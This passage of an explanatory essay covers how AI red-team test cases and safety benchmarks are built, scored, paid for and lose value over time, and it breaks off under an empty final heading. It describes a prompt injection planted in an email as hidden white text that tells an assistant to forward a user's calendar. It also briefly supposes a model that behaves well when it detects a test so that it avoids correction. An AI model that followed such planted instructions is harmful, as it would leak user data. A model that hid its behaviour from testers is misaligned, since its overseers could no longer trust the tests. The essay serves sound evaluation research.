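# Replacing red-team test cases over time: how new safety tests are produced, paid for and kept independent of model developers

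## What red-team test cases are and who uses them

A red-team test case is an input or simulated situation written to make an AI model behave unsafely, together with a rule for judging what the model does. Developers, the companies and groups that train models, run these cases before and after release to find weaknesses. Outside researchers, governments and business customers use the results to decide how far to trust a model.

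In an invented example, a user asks an AI assistant that can read her mailbox and send mail on her behalf to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, a newsletter from a furniture shop, contains an instruction in white type on a white background to forward her calendar to an address she has never written to. The mailbox and calendar are fake and the address belongs to the tester, so nobody is harmed whatever the assistant does.

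The input here is everything the model receives, which includes the user's request and the mailbox containing the doctored newsletter. The forbidden outcome is that the calendar reaches the strange address. The judging rule is how the tester decides whether that happened, for instance by searching the outgoing mail log for a message to that address with calendar entries in it. Even in this easy case, the tester has to decide how to score some outcomes. The assistant might write the message but stop to ask the user's permission before sending it. It might also crash before it opens the newsletter, and it would then pass without providing any evidence that it is safe.

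An attack like the one in the furniture newsletter is called a prompt injection. Instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, divert it from its user's task. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many requests the developer wants refused. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions, and the newsletter attack would be "indirect".

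Jailbreaks are harder to judge than the calendar case because the forbidden outcome is usually harmful text, and someone has to decide what counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm, while only five developed their own. The study then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The judges agreed unanimously on 928 responses, nearly all of them failed attacks. A human annotator counted 48 of the 1,040 responses as successful attacks, and 39 of those were among the 112 on which the judges disagreed. One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%, a gap that was not significant after statistical correction), and another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). By the human labels,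 the two models were about equally vulnerable. The first judge had missed fake news and fake reviews, and the second had counted some refusals as successful attacks, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or weapons. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are only a reference point.

### Failure rate and attack success rate

Testers report results as two easily confused rates. The failure rate is the share of test cases on which a model behaves unsafely. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make it fail, and a tester may make many attempts at a single case.

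Suppose a set has 100 cases, and 1 in 100 attempts succeeds on each. The attack success rate is 1% however many attempts the tester makes, but the failure rate, the share of cases on which at least one attempt succeeds, rises with the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Attempts per case | Attack success rate | Cases failed, out of 100 (expected) |
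|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | about 10 |
| 90 | 1% | about 60 |
| 392 | 1% | about 98 |
| 1,000 | 1% | practically all |

Every row describes the same model. A developer could truthfully report that it resists 99% of attacks, even though an attacker who keeps trying could break it every time.

Repeated attempts can succeed less often in practice than the formula predicts. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models and runs attack contests, measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after a hundred. The most likely reason for the gap is that some cases succeed quickly and others hardly ever do, which an average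 over attempts hides. The formula therefore shows the direction of the effect but is not reliable for extrapolating from a single-attempt figure.

Differences in the number of attempts can easily hide the difference between models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, posted figures in which a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time and fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% for fifteen attempts against Claude Opus 5. Comparing Sol's single-attempt rate with Opus 5's fifteen-attempt rate would make a tenfold gap look small.

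Researchers make this mistake in published papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that what papers call an attack success rate often counts the harmful requests that an attacker eventually got answered, which makes it a failure rate. They criticize a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%, because the new method's score used the best of 392 responses to each request and the rival's used a single response. The bias can also run the other way. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the rate for the same attack can drop sharply if the tester requires it to work on repeated runs.

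The number of attempts and the judging rule can also combine to raise the measured failure rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests without any jailbreak. The model answered none of them when asked once. After a hundred tries at each, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted all fifty as failures, and a stricter AI judge counted half. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, so the 100% figure is unreliable. The 50% figure is more troubling because it suggests that a model that refuses once may comply if someone keeps asking, though the researchers had not checked the stricter judge against human labels.

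### Benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that testers give to every model in the same way and score by the same rule, so that the scores are comparable. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, carried out as an adversary would. The term comes from military and security exercises in which one group plays the enemy, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes its origin as an exercise in adversarial thinking, not a technical protocol. Red teamers try something else when a model refuses, so two searches rarely try the same inputs and their results are hard to compare.

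Red teaming and benchmarks support different claims. Chouldechova and colleagues call exploratory red teaming an "existence proof": a tester who gets the calendar out of the mailbox once has shown that it can happen, but not how often. A benchmark measures frequency, at least for its own cases. How much a perfect score is worth depends on how rare the failure is, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a benchmark of 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 100 prompts would get a perfect score about 0.5% of the time, and a model that fails half as often would get one about 7% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence for the better model. If both models failed a tenth as often, those figures would rise to 59% and 77%, and a perfect score would hardly help to tell them apart. By this argument, no fixed set of affordable size is large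 enough to test for rare and catastrophic failures.

Kaur's arithmetic depends on the prompts being roughly independent trials, and it does not account for an attacker with a better idea. Willison (2026), a software developer, was impressed that 6,000 attempts to subvert an AI assistant in a public challenge had all failed. He still would not deploy a system where a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

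A finding from a search can become an item in a benchmark. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened with DALL-E 3, an image generator. Red teamers exploring freely found gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. After a campaign, staff have to decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. That decision in effect supplies the forbidden outcome. For some of the DALL-E 3 gaps, OpenAI then used the red teamers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 generate many similar ones. An automated classifier checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten each prompt. OpenAI could then repeat the test on any later version at little cost.

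The furniture newsletter could become a test set in the same way. Someone discovers that white text works, writes down the input and the judging rule, and makes fifty versions with other senders, languages and tasks. The set can now be used to compare models, but it no longer includes an adversary who adapts after each refusal, and it records only one weakness that somebody found in one model at one time.

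Testers make this trade largely because searching is expensive. Ahmad and colleagues say that human red teaming takes so much time and money that turning its findings into reusable evaluations is critical. Others pay the public to search for failures, through contests or bounties (payments to whoever reports a failure that meets stated conditions). In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported in October 2026 that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan uses the attacks from its contests in its own tests and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks.

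### Developer, tester, funder and the people who rely on the result

The developer wants to learn of failures early, privately and in enough detail to fix them, but it also wants to publish a good score. These aims conflict because the cases most useful for fixing the model are the ones that make it look worst.

Testers, who write or run the cases, include employees of the developer, contractors and people competing for prizes. They need access to the model in roughly the form users will get, and the researchers among them usually want to publish. They can also have their own interests at stake. Ahmad and colleagues warn that outside testers who see a model before release may gain an unfair advantage in research or business. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about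 the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

The funder pays for test cases and wants them to stay useful long enough to justify the cost. Developers, governments and testing firms can all be funders, and one organisation can have several roles. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls its findings. Gray Swan is also releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia, whose model had the worst prompt-injection result on the tracker, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. That result gives little sign of favouritism, but readers would want to know about the connection.

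Regulators and customers rely on test results they did not produce. Regulators need evidence to support their decisions, and Kaur notes that they have begun to treat developers' safety evaluations as their main empirical basis. Customers want to know how a model will behave in their own products and how it compares with the alternatives. Developers' own documents often make that comparison impossible. VentureBeat compared several and found that Anthropic's May 2026 card gave prompt-injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, OpenAI's April 2026 card gave a single score on a different test, and Google had published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

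Some customers need tests that stay the same. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, considers firms that build a language model into products such as clinical research software. When the supplier updates the model, the product's behaviour may change even if its code has not. These firms have to rerun the same tests after every update and keep records that will satisfy an auditor.

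If a test set never changes, a developer has time to learn it. Once the developer has the cases, it can fix the weaknesses they reveal, as intended, but it can also train on the cases themselves or on close copies. Publishing the cases lets other researchers check a tester's work, but the cases may then end up in training data, which is why Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private. Withholding every case from the developer would keep the scores valid, but the developer couldn't use the cases to fix the weaknesses.

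Developers are getting faster at red-teaming their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming model trained to find vulnerabilities so that OpenAI can fix them before wider deployment. According to the same document, OpenAI's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another.

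Suppose a developer learns of the furniture newsletter and trains its assistant against it, and the assistant then passes all fifty versions. The assistant may have learned not to follow instructions in emails, or it may have learned only to distrust white text in newsletters, in which case an attack through a calendar invitation could still work. Customers and regulators can't tell which it learned, because they see only the score, and the score is the same in both cases. How can tests stay informative when developers learn from them?

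## How a fixed set of test cases loses its value

Test decay happens when a test set becomes less able to show how a model behaves on cases outside the set. If a model fails 50 of 500 new cases, 10% is a fair estimate of how often it would fail on similar, unwritten cases. A year later, the developer's next model might fail only 2% of the same 500 cases, and that may greatly underestimate how often it would fail on unwritten ones. MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, calls this a quiet failure because testers keep producing scores and grades that no longer reflect the risk.

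A fixed set of test cases loses its value for five main reasons: developers patch known cases narrowly, the cases contaminate training data, developers choose the model version that scores best, scores saturate, and models recognise that they are being tested. All five can happen without anyone cheating, but they need different remedies. For example, hiding the cases makes patching much harder but doesn't help if every model already passes the test.

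### Patching and contamination

In narrow patching, a developer trains a model to pass particular test cases without changing how it behaves on others like them. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% and the developer has 400 of the tester's 500 cases. The developer trains the model until it passes all 400. The model still fails about 10 of the remaining 100, so its measured failure rate on the whole set is about 2%, but it still fails 10% of similar cases outside the set.

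The developer has to train on the test cases deliberately, but it need not intend to mislead anyone. Red teaming is meant to find failures so that developers can fix them, and the developer may believe that its fix works beyond the reported cases.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same budget but with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate test built from Arena-style prompts, with limited benefit on other tasks. The experiment measured answer quality, not safety, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. It still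 shows how much a score can rise when training resembles the test.

Singh and colleagues connect such effects to Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A failure rate on 500 cases is informative as long as developers can lower it only by making the model safer. Once customers compare models by that rate and developers have the cases, training on the cases is an easier way to lower it.

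Contamination is the presence of test cases, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers collect text from much of the internet, where published test sets are available. According to MLCommons, many developers have policies against training on test data but find it hard to keep the data out of such large collections.

The clearest example comes from programming. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a 2023 finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. Chance would almost never produce that split. Memorisation is the more natural explanation, though the recent problems may have been somewhat harder. Truong and colleagues also point out that a tester who runs a private set through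 a developer's servers has to send the full text of every case, which the developer may log.

In a programming test, contamination raises the score because the model has already seen the solutions. The effect on a safety test is harder to predict. A web page that lists attacks alongside refusals might teach a model to refuse those attacks, but a page that reproduces the harmful answers might teach it to comply. Inflated safety scores are more worrying than deflated ones because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

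### Choosing the version that scores best

Even if no case ever leaks, a developer can get a misleading score by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Suppose it has 100 versions, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and the tester runs each on 500 cases. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. Under a normal approximation, the lowest of 100 independent results is expected to be about 2.5 standard errors below the true rate, or about 6.6%. The developer would appear to have cut the failure rate by a third, although the released version's true rate is still 10%.

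The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Real versions of one model share most of their training and tend to fail on the same cases, so their scores differ less by chance. If half the variance in their scores is common to all of them, the expected best score is about 7.6%. A larger test set also reduces chance differences. With 2,000 cases and independent versions, the expected best score would be about 8.3%.

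Developers who deliberately choose the model version that does best on a safety test can inflate the score without intending to. The choice looks like responsible engineering, and if the versions really differ, it will often pick a safer one. The mistake is to report the winning score as an unbiased estimate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, makes the general point that if developers use a test set repeatedly to find the model with the smallest error, that error will understate the model's true error, sometimes substantially.

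Choosing the best of many model versions can inflate a score even when the prompts keep changing, because some versions score well partly by chance. On Chatbot Arena, where users constantly write new prompts, Singh and colleagues found that the organisers let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

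To see how much luck was involved, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a developer could still have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The evidence on larger numbers of versions is weaker. It comes from simulation, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the gain inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

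### Saturation and evaluation awareness

Saturation, the bunching of scores near the maximum, can also happen without anyone intending it. Truong and colleagues report that GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, saturated within a year of its launch. Models may have become better at what the test measures, in which case every score is accurate.

Even then, as Kaur's arithmetic showed, a perfect score on a few hundred cases hardly distinguishes between two models that both fail rarely. Saturation can also hide the other reasons a test set loses value. If every developer has patched the public cases, scores will be near perfect, just as they would be if every model had become safe.

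Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It distorts a score only if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, so researchers have to measure both how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does. In the furniture-newsletter test, the clues might be a mailbox with only a dozen messages, all from the same morning, and an address that doesn't plausibly belong to any person or firm.

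Suppose 60% of the cases contain clues like these, and the model never fails on those cases but fails on 10% of the rest. The measured failure rate is then 4%, while the rate in real use, where there are no such clues, is 10%. New cases with the same clues will also give 4%, so they will not reveal the problem. Evaluation awareness differs in this way from patching and contamination, where cases the developer has never seen can expose the true rate.

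If a developer's safety training consists mostly of artificial situations, a model may learn to behave safely when a situation looks artificial, without anyone having planned it. More troublingly, a model may have goals its developer would correct, and behave well in tests because that makes correction less likely. These two explanations have very different implications for safety, but they could produce the same score.

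### Why a hidden set also wears out

Keeping the cases secret prevents the simplest kind of patching, but the developer can still learn from the scores. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed a theory of how fast this can happen in data analysis and prediction contests. The theory also applies to a held-out set of test cases, which the developer has not seen, if each failure counts as an error and the tester drew the cases at random from the kind of situation the test is meant to cover.

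Measurement error is easiest to bound when a developer settles on all its models before it sees any score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from a standard bound for k models and n test cases. The probability that any model's measured rate differs from its true rate by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 500 cases and 95% confidence, a single model's measured rate is within 6.1 percentage points of its true rate. The margin is 9.1 points for 100 models and only 11.4 for 10,000, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

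The bound no longer applies if the developer uses earlier scores to design later models, because its queries are then adaptive and the new models are no longer independent of the hidden cases. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack on an ordinary contest leaderboard. A contestant has to guess thousands of hidden yes-or-no labels, and the leaderboard shows the accuracy of each attempt. The contestant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for every label. The vote combines their slight advantages on the hidden labels, so the leaderboard score rises steadily even though the contestant has learned nothing that would help with new data.

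After k submissions to a set of n test cases, the false improvement is on the order of √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore makes it ten times larger, as long as k stays well below n. If all the models were fixed in advance, the same increase in their number would multiply the margin of error by roughly 1.4 at most.

Adaptive queries weaken the guarantee so much because each score multiplies the number of models a developer might submit next. For a developer with a given way of working, the eleventh model depends on the ten scores it has already received, so there is a possible eleventh model for every possible sequence of ten scores. A score on 500 cases can take 501 values, which makes about 10²⁷ sequences. A guarantee for the eleventh model has to allow for all of them, and the bound above then gives a margin of about 26 points, too wide to tell a 2% failure rate from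 a 10% one. The tester can make the set last longer by revealing less in each answer. If it had answered only "pass" or "fail" each time, there would be 1,024 sequences and the margin would be about 10 points.

Even a little adaptation to a test set can make its results misleading. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which 10,000 attributes had no relation to a random label. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a held-out set of 10,000 examples, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the same held-out set. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The analyst had used the held-out set in only two stages, once to choose the attributes and once to test the classifier.

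The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt propose as a remedy, limits what contestants learn. It reports a new score only if the latest model beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the reported score can improve only about twenty times, however many models a contestant submits. Few different sequences of answers are then possible, so the same counting argument gives a much better guarantee. The worst-case errors compare as follows, leaving out constant factors:

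| Feedback from the tester | Growth of the error with k models and n cases |
|---|---|
| None until all models are fixed | √(log k / n) |
| A precise score for every model | at least √(k / n) under the majority-vote attack |
| The Ladder | at most (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) |

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), so the Ladder's dependence on k is close to the best possible. When they ran a version of their attack with 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly biased, while the Ladder was barely biased. On real submissions to a photo-quality contest with 200 teams, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the ordinary one, so using it would have made very little difference to honest contestants.

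The Ladder's guarantee is weaker if contestants use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that tested ten model families separately and pooled the results would create the same problem.

A more basic drawback for safety testing is that the Ladder repeats the previous version's score when a developer submits a worse one. That suits a contest, where only each team's best entry counts, but a customer about to install the new version needs to know that it is worse.

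Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, fits the problem better. In a safety version, the developer first measures its model's failure rate on its own cases, and the tester compares that figure with the rate on the hidden cases. If the two agree to within a threshold that includes some random noise, the tester returns the developer's own figure, and the developer learns only that it was roughly right. If they disagree, the tester returns the hidden rate with noise added and uses up one of a fixed number of corrections. The tester stops answering when no corrections are left. A developer whose model fails none of its 400 patched cases would use one correction to learn that the real rate is around 10%.

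Suppose the developer asks m questions, the budget is B, and the tester wants every answer to be within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of hidden cases needed is of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of questions enters only through a logarithm, so it matters much less than B, the number of times the developer's own figure is wrong. A developer that keeps good tests of its own can therefore check them against the hidden set very many times, but one that makes only narrow fixes will soon reach the limit on B.

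These guarantees are far too demanding for real safety tests. With the constants in Thresholdout's proof, answering 100 questions to within 5 percentage points, with ten corrections, would require about 55 million hidden cases. The Ladder's guarantee for 100 submissions on 500 cases allows an error of about 40 points. Both methods do much better in experiments than in the worst case. Thresholdout, with looser settings than the proof requires, stayed within about 4 points of the truth on the random data that had misled the ordinary test. These results support limiting feedback and making it less precise, but testers cannot use the formulas to predict how long a given set of cases will last.

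### Reuse has done less harm than the theory allows

Studies of real contests have found much less damage than these worst cases suggest. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined over 100 contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. They compared rankings on the public leaderboard, which contestants could consult as they worked, with final rankings on a separate test set. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new images as on the old ones, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025).

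*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automated searches for the best training settings and checked the settings they selected on separate data. Selecting on the validation score did at least some harm in roughly 40% of the searches.

Three things may explain why reuse did so little harm in the contests. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* cites work showing that test reuse causes less bias when each item has many possible labels. The test sets were also large. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine learning test sets usually have at least ten thousand examples, which keeps the error small if developers never consult the set while designing their models.

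Safety testing has few of these protections. A developer that receives a list of failures learns much more than whether its latest model beat the last one. It sees the input, the response and often the reason the response was unsafe, and it trains on them. Safety sets are often small, and each case usually has only two outcomes, safe or unsafe.

Safety tests also differ from Kaggle competitions in what the tester can hide. Kaggle contestants normally have the test inputs and lack only the correct labels, which they would have to infer from their scores. In a safety test, a developer who has the input has hardly anything left to infer, because the correct behaviour is usually obvious from the case itself. Anyone who reads the furniture newsletter, for example, knows that the assistant should not forward the calendar.

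Rankings are also less useful for safety than for a contest. A customer wants to know not only which model is safer but also whether the failure rate is 2% or 10%, and the ranking could stay the same even if every model were riskier than its score suggests. The final test in a Kaggle contest also comes from the same source as the public one, whereas attackers choose their inputs and have no reason to choose ones that resemble last year's test.

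The contest studies suggest that a tester who keeps the cases hidden and releases only occasional overall scores can probably reuse them more often than worst-case theory would allow. But the studies give little reason to trust a set after the developer has trained on the failures it revealed.

Even a hidden test set can lose its value over time. ARC-AGI is a set of reasoning puzzles with a private version that its organisers have used in contests since 2019. After about 10,000 evaluations over four years, the organisers suggested, but did not prove, that contestants had overfitted to the private version using only what their scores revealed about it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports this and includes it in a list of possible failure modes.

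### How well existing benchmarks resist decay

McGregor and colleagues used their BenchRisk system to rate how well 26 benchmarks guard against 57 ways of misleading the people who rely on them. One of the system's five dimensions is longevity, which covers failures that make a benchmark less reliable over time. Scores range from 0, if the benchmark's makers have mitigated none of the known risks, to 100, if they have mitigated all of them.

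| Benchmark | What it tests | Longevity score |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Safety of general chatbots | 75 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | Reasoning puzzles | 52 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult language tasks | 28 |
| MLCommons 0.5 | Safety (predecessor of AILuminate) | 21 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | Reasoning puzzles | 9 |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | Harmful requests | 5 |
| AIRBench | Risks named in regulations and company policies | 4 |
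| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic text | 0 |

Apart from AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, no benchmark scored above 28, and the median was between 5 and 6. The two versions of ARC-AGI are useful to compare because they measure the same thing and differ mainly in who can see the puzzles.

A longevity score rates the precautions a benchmark's makers have taken, but doesn't measure how much the benchmark has decayed. For each failure mode, the researchers estimate a severity and initially assume the failure is certain to happen. They then lower the severity or the likelihood for each precaution. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, the risk is 0.8. Restricting evaluation on demand cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls to 0.24 and the benchmark receives the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, had no such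 restriction and received no points for this failure mode.

The severities and reductions are expert judgements, and five of the researchers agreed only moderately when they separately rated one benchmark. AILuminate's high score needs particular caution because some people worked on both AILuminate and BenchRisk, which grew out of work on AILuminate's predecessor. McGregor and colleagues also tried to check whether benchmarks with high longevity scores take longer to saturate, but they had usable data on only seven benchmarks, which they say is far too few for a conclusion.

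The low scores mostly result from good scientific practice. Academic researchers publish their test cases so that others can repeat the work, and conferences encourage this. McGregor and colleagues criticize the use of public benchmarks to decide whether a commercial model is safe to deploy. They do not think every benchmark should be secret, since public ones can be more useful for research.

### When the fix works

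The hardest case to classify is one in which training on a published test protects the assistant against the whole class of attack. A tester publishes the furniture newsletter, and the developer uses it to train its assistant. The assistant now ignores instructions in emails, calendar invitations and web pages, whatever the colour of the text. Its failure rate falls to zero on both the fifty newsletter cases and similar attacks that nobody has published.

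The newsletter exposed a weakness that has since been trained against, so it is no longer a useful measurement. Before that training, a pass was some evidence that a model could resist hidden instructions in general. Now a developer could get the same pass by fixing the model's responses to just fifty newsletters, and only attacks the model has not been trained on can show whether its resistance is general.

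*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes a proposal to estimate how much a model has overfitted to a reused test by measuring how much information it takes to describe the model to an expert who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test. By analogy, a fix that can be described briefly without mentioning the test cases, such as "treat text in emails as information, not as instructions", is more likely to generalise than one that amounts to a list of fifty suspicious newsletters. This comparison can help developers think about fixes, but it can't be run as a test on a finished system because they rarely know exactly what their training has taught a model.

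The fix gave the funder who paid for the newsletter case a safer assistant, which is worth more than another year of valid scores. The case is also still useful, because later training might undo the fix, and running the fifty newsletters after each update is an easy way to catch that. A new failure would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong, though another pass would reveal very little.

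## Telling a safer model from an outdated test

When a model's failure rate on an established test set falls, the model may have become safer, or the set may have become outdated, for instance because the developer trained on it. Often both will be true. The obvious way to find out is to write new cases the developer has never seen, run the model on them and compare the two failure rates.

### Comparing old cases with fresh ones

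Suppose a new model fails 10 of 500 old cases (2%) and 50 of 500 fresh ones (10%). The gap is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 500), or about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 11 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but the gap does not by itself show that the model's real failure rate is five times the published one.

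A worse score on the fresh cases doesn't yet show that a model has learned the old set, because the fresh cases may be harder. Their writers had probably read the old set, seen what models now refuse and tried to write more effective cases. A model with no exposure to the old set might also do worse on the fresh one.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) encountered this problem when testing guardrails, which are models that screen requests before they reach the main model. The study compared their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts written for the study. Every guardrail was less accurate on the new prompts, by between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points. Young suggests that contamination may be the cause.

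But the two sets also differ in their mix of harmless and harmful prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless ones that a guardrail should let through, compared with 10 of the new ones. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B lets most prompts through, so it scores well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones. Its accuracy was 51.1% on the public set and 24.8% on the new one. If it let through the same share of harmless prompts in both sets, it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, and nearly all of the 26-point drop comes from the different mix.

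The same calculation for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B shows a fall from 91% to 30%, which the mix can't explain. But the new prompts were also designed to be subtler, so Qwen3Guard may have memorised public prompts or may just be bad at subtle ones. Young concedes that the gap does not prove contamination.

### An older model as a control

A tester can estimate how much harder the fresh cases are by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before the old set was published. If that model fails 30% of the old cases and 32% of the fresh ones, the estimated difference is two percentage points.

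| | Old cases failed | Fresh cases failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| New model | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Difference between models | 28 points | 22 points | 6 points |

The older model can't have learned the old cases, so its gap between the two sets reflects a difference in difficulty. That difference accounts for about 2 points of the new model's 8-point gap, leaving 6 for decay. The new model's failure rate is 28 points lower than the older model's on the old set and 22 points lower on the fresh one. Most of the improvement is therefore real, and the developer has both a safer model and an outdated test. The new model's 2% failure rate on the old set is still badly misleading, because the model would fail about 8% of unseen cases of the same difficulty.

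The control adds uncertainty, because the older model's rates are estimates too. If the errors in all four rates are independent, the 95% interval for the 6-point remainder runs from just below zero to about 12 points. The original gap was clearly not due to chance, but the tester now can't quite rule out that difficulty explains all of it. Running both models on the same cases helps somewhat, because a case that is unusually hard for one will often be hard for the other. Adding cases helps more reliably, and with 2,000 in each set the interval would shrink to about 3 to 9 points.

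All this assumes that the extra difficulty adds the same number of percentage points to both models' failure rates, which is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. The difficulty could instead raise both models' odds of failure by the same proportion. Going from 30% to 32% raises the odds by about 10%, and the same rise would take the new model only from 2% to about 2.2%. In that case, difficulty would explain hardly any of the gap.

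If the older model fails almost everything, the assumption can mislead in the other direction. Suppose it fails 97% of the old cases and 98.5% of the fresh ones. The gap is only 1.5 points, but the odds of failure have roughly doubled. The same doubling would raise a new model's failure rate from 20% on the old cases to about 34% on the fresh ones, even if the old cases had not decayed at all. An older model is most useful as a control when its failure rate is fairly close to the new model's.

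It is also a mistake to assume that the old and fresh sets are equally difficult if testers wrote either set against one of the models. Red teamers tend to keep the attempts that worked. If they developed the fresh cases on the new model and discarded those it handled safely, the new model will fail many of the remaining cases because they were selected that way, while those cases may not be unusually hard for the older model. If the old set consists of attacks that once succeeded against the older model, that model's failure rate on the set will be too high, the fresh cases will look easier than they are, and the tester will overestimate decay. Testers can avoid both errors by trying out draft cases on a third model, or by keeping every case they write whether or not it works.

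An older model may also behave safely because it is incompetent. In the furniture-newsletter test, an assistant that can't find the calendar won't leak it, even if it tries to follow the hidden instruction. If the fresh cases involve longer or more complicated tasks than the old ones, the older model may fail fewer of them for this reason alone, and its failure rate would then be no guide to how hard they are for a capable model.

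### Comparisons on real tests

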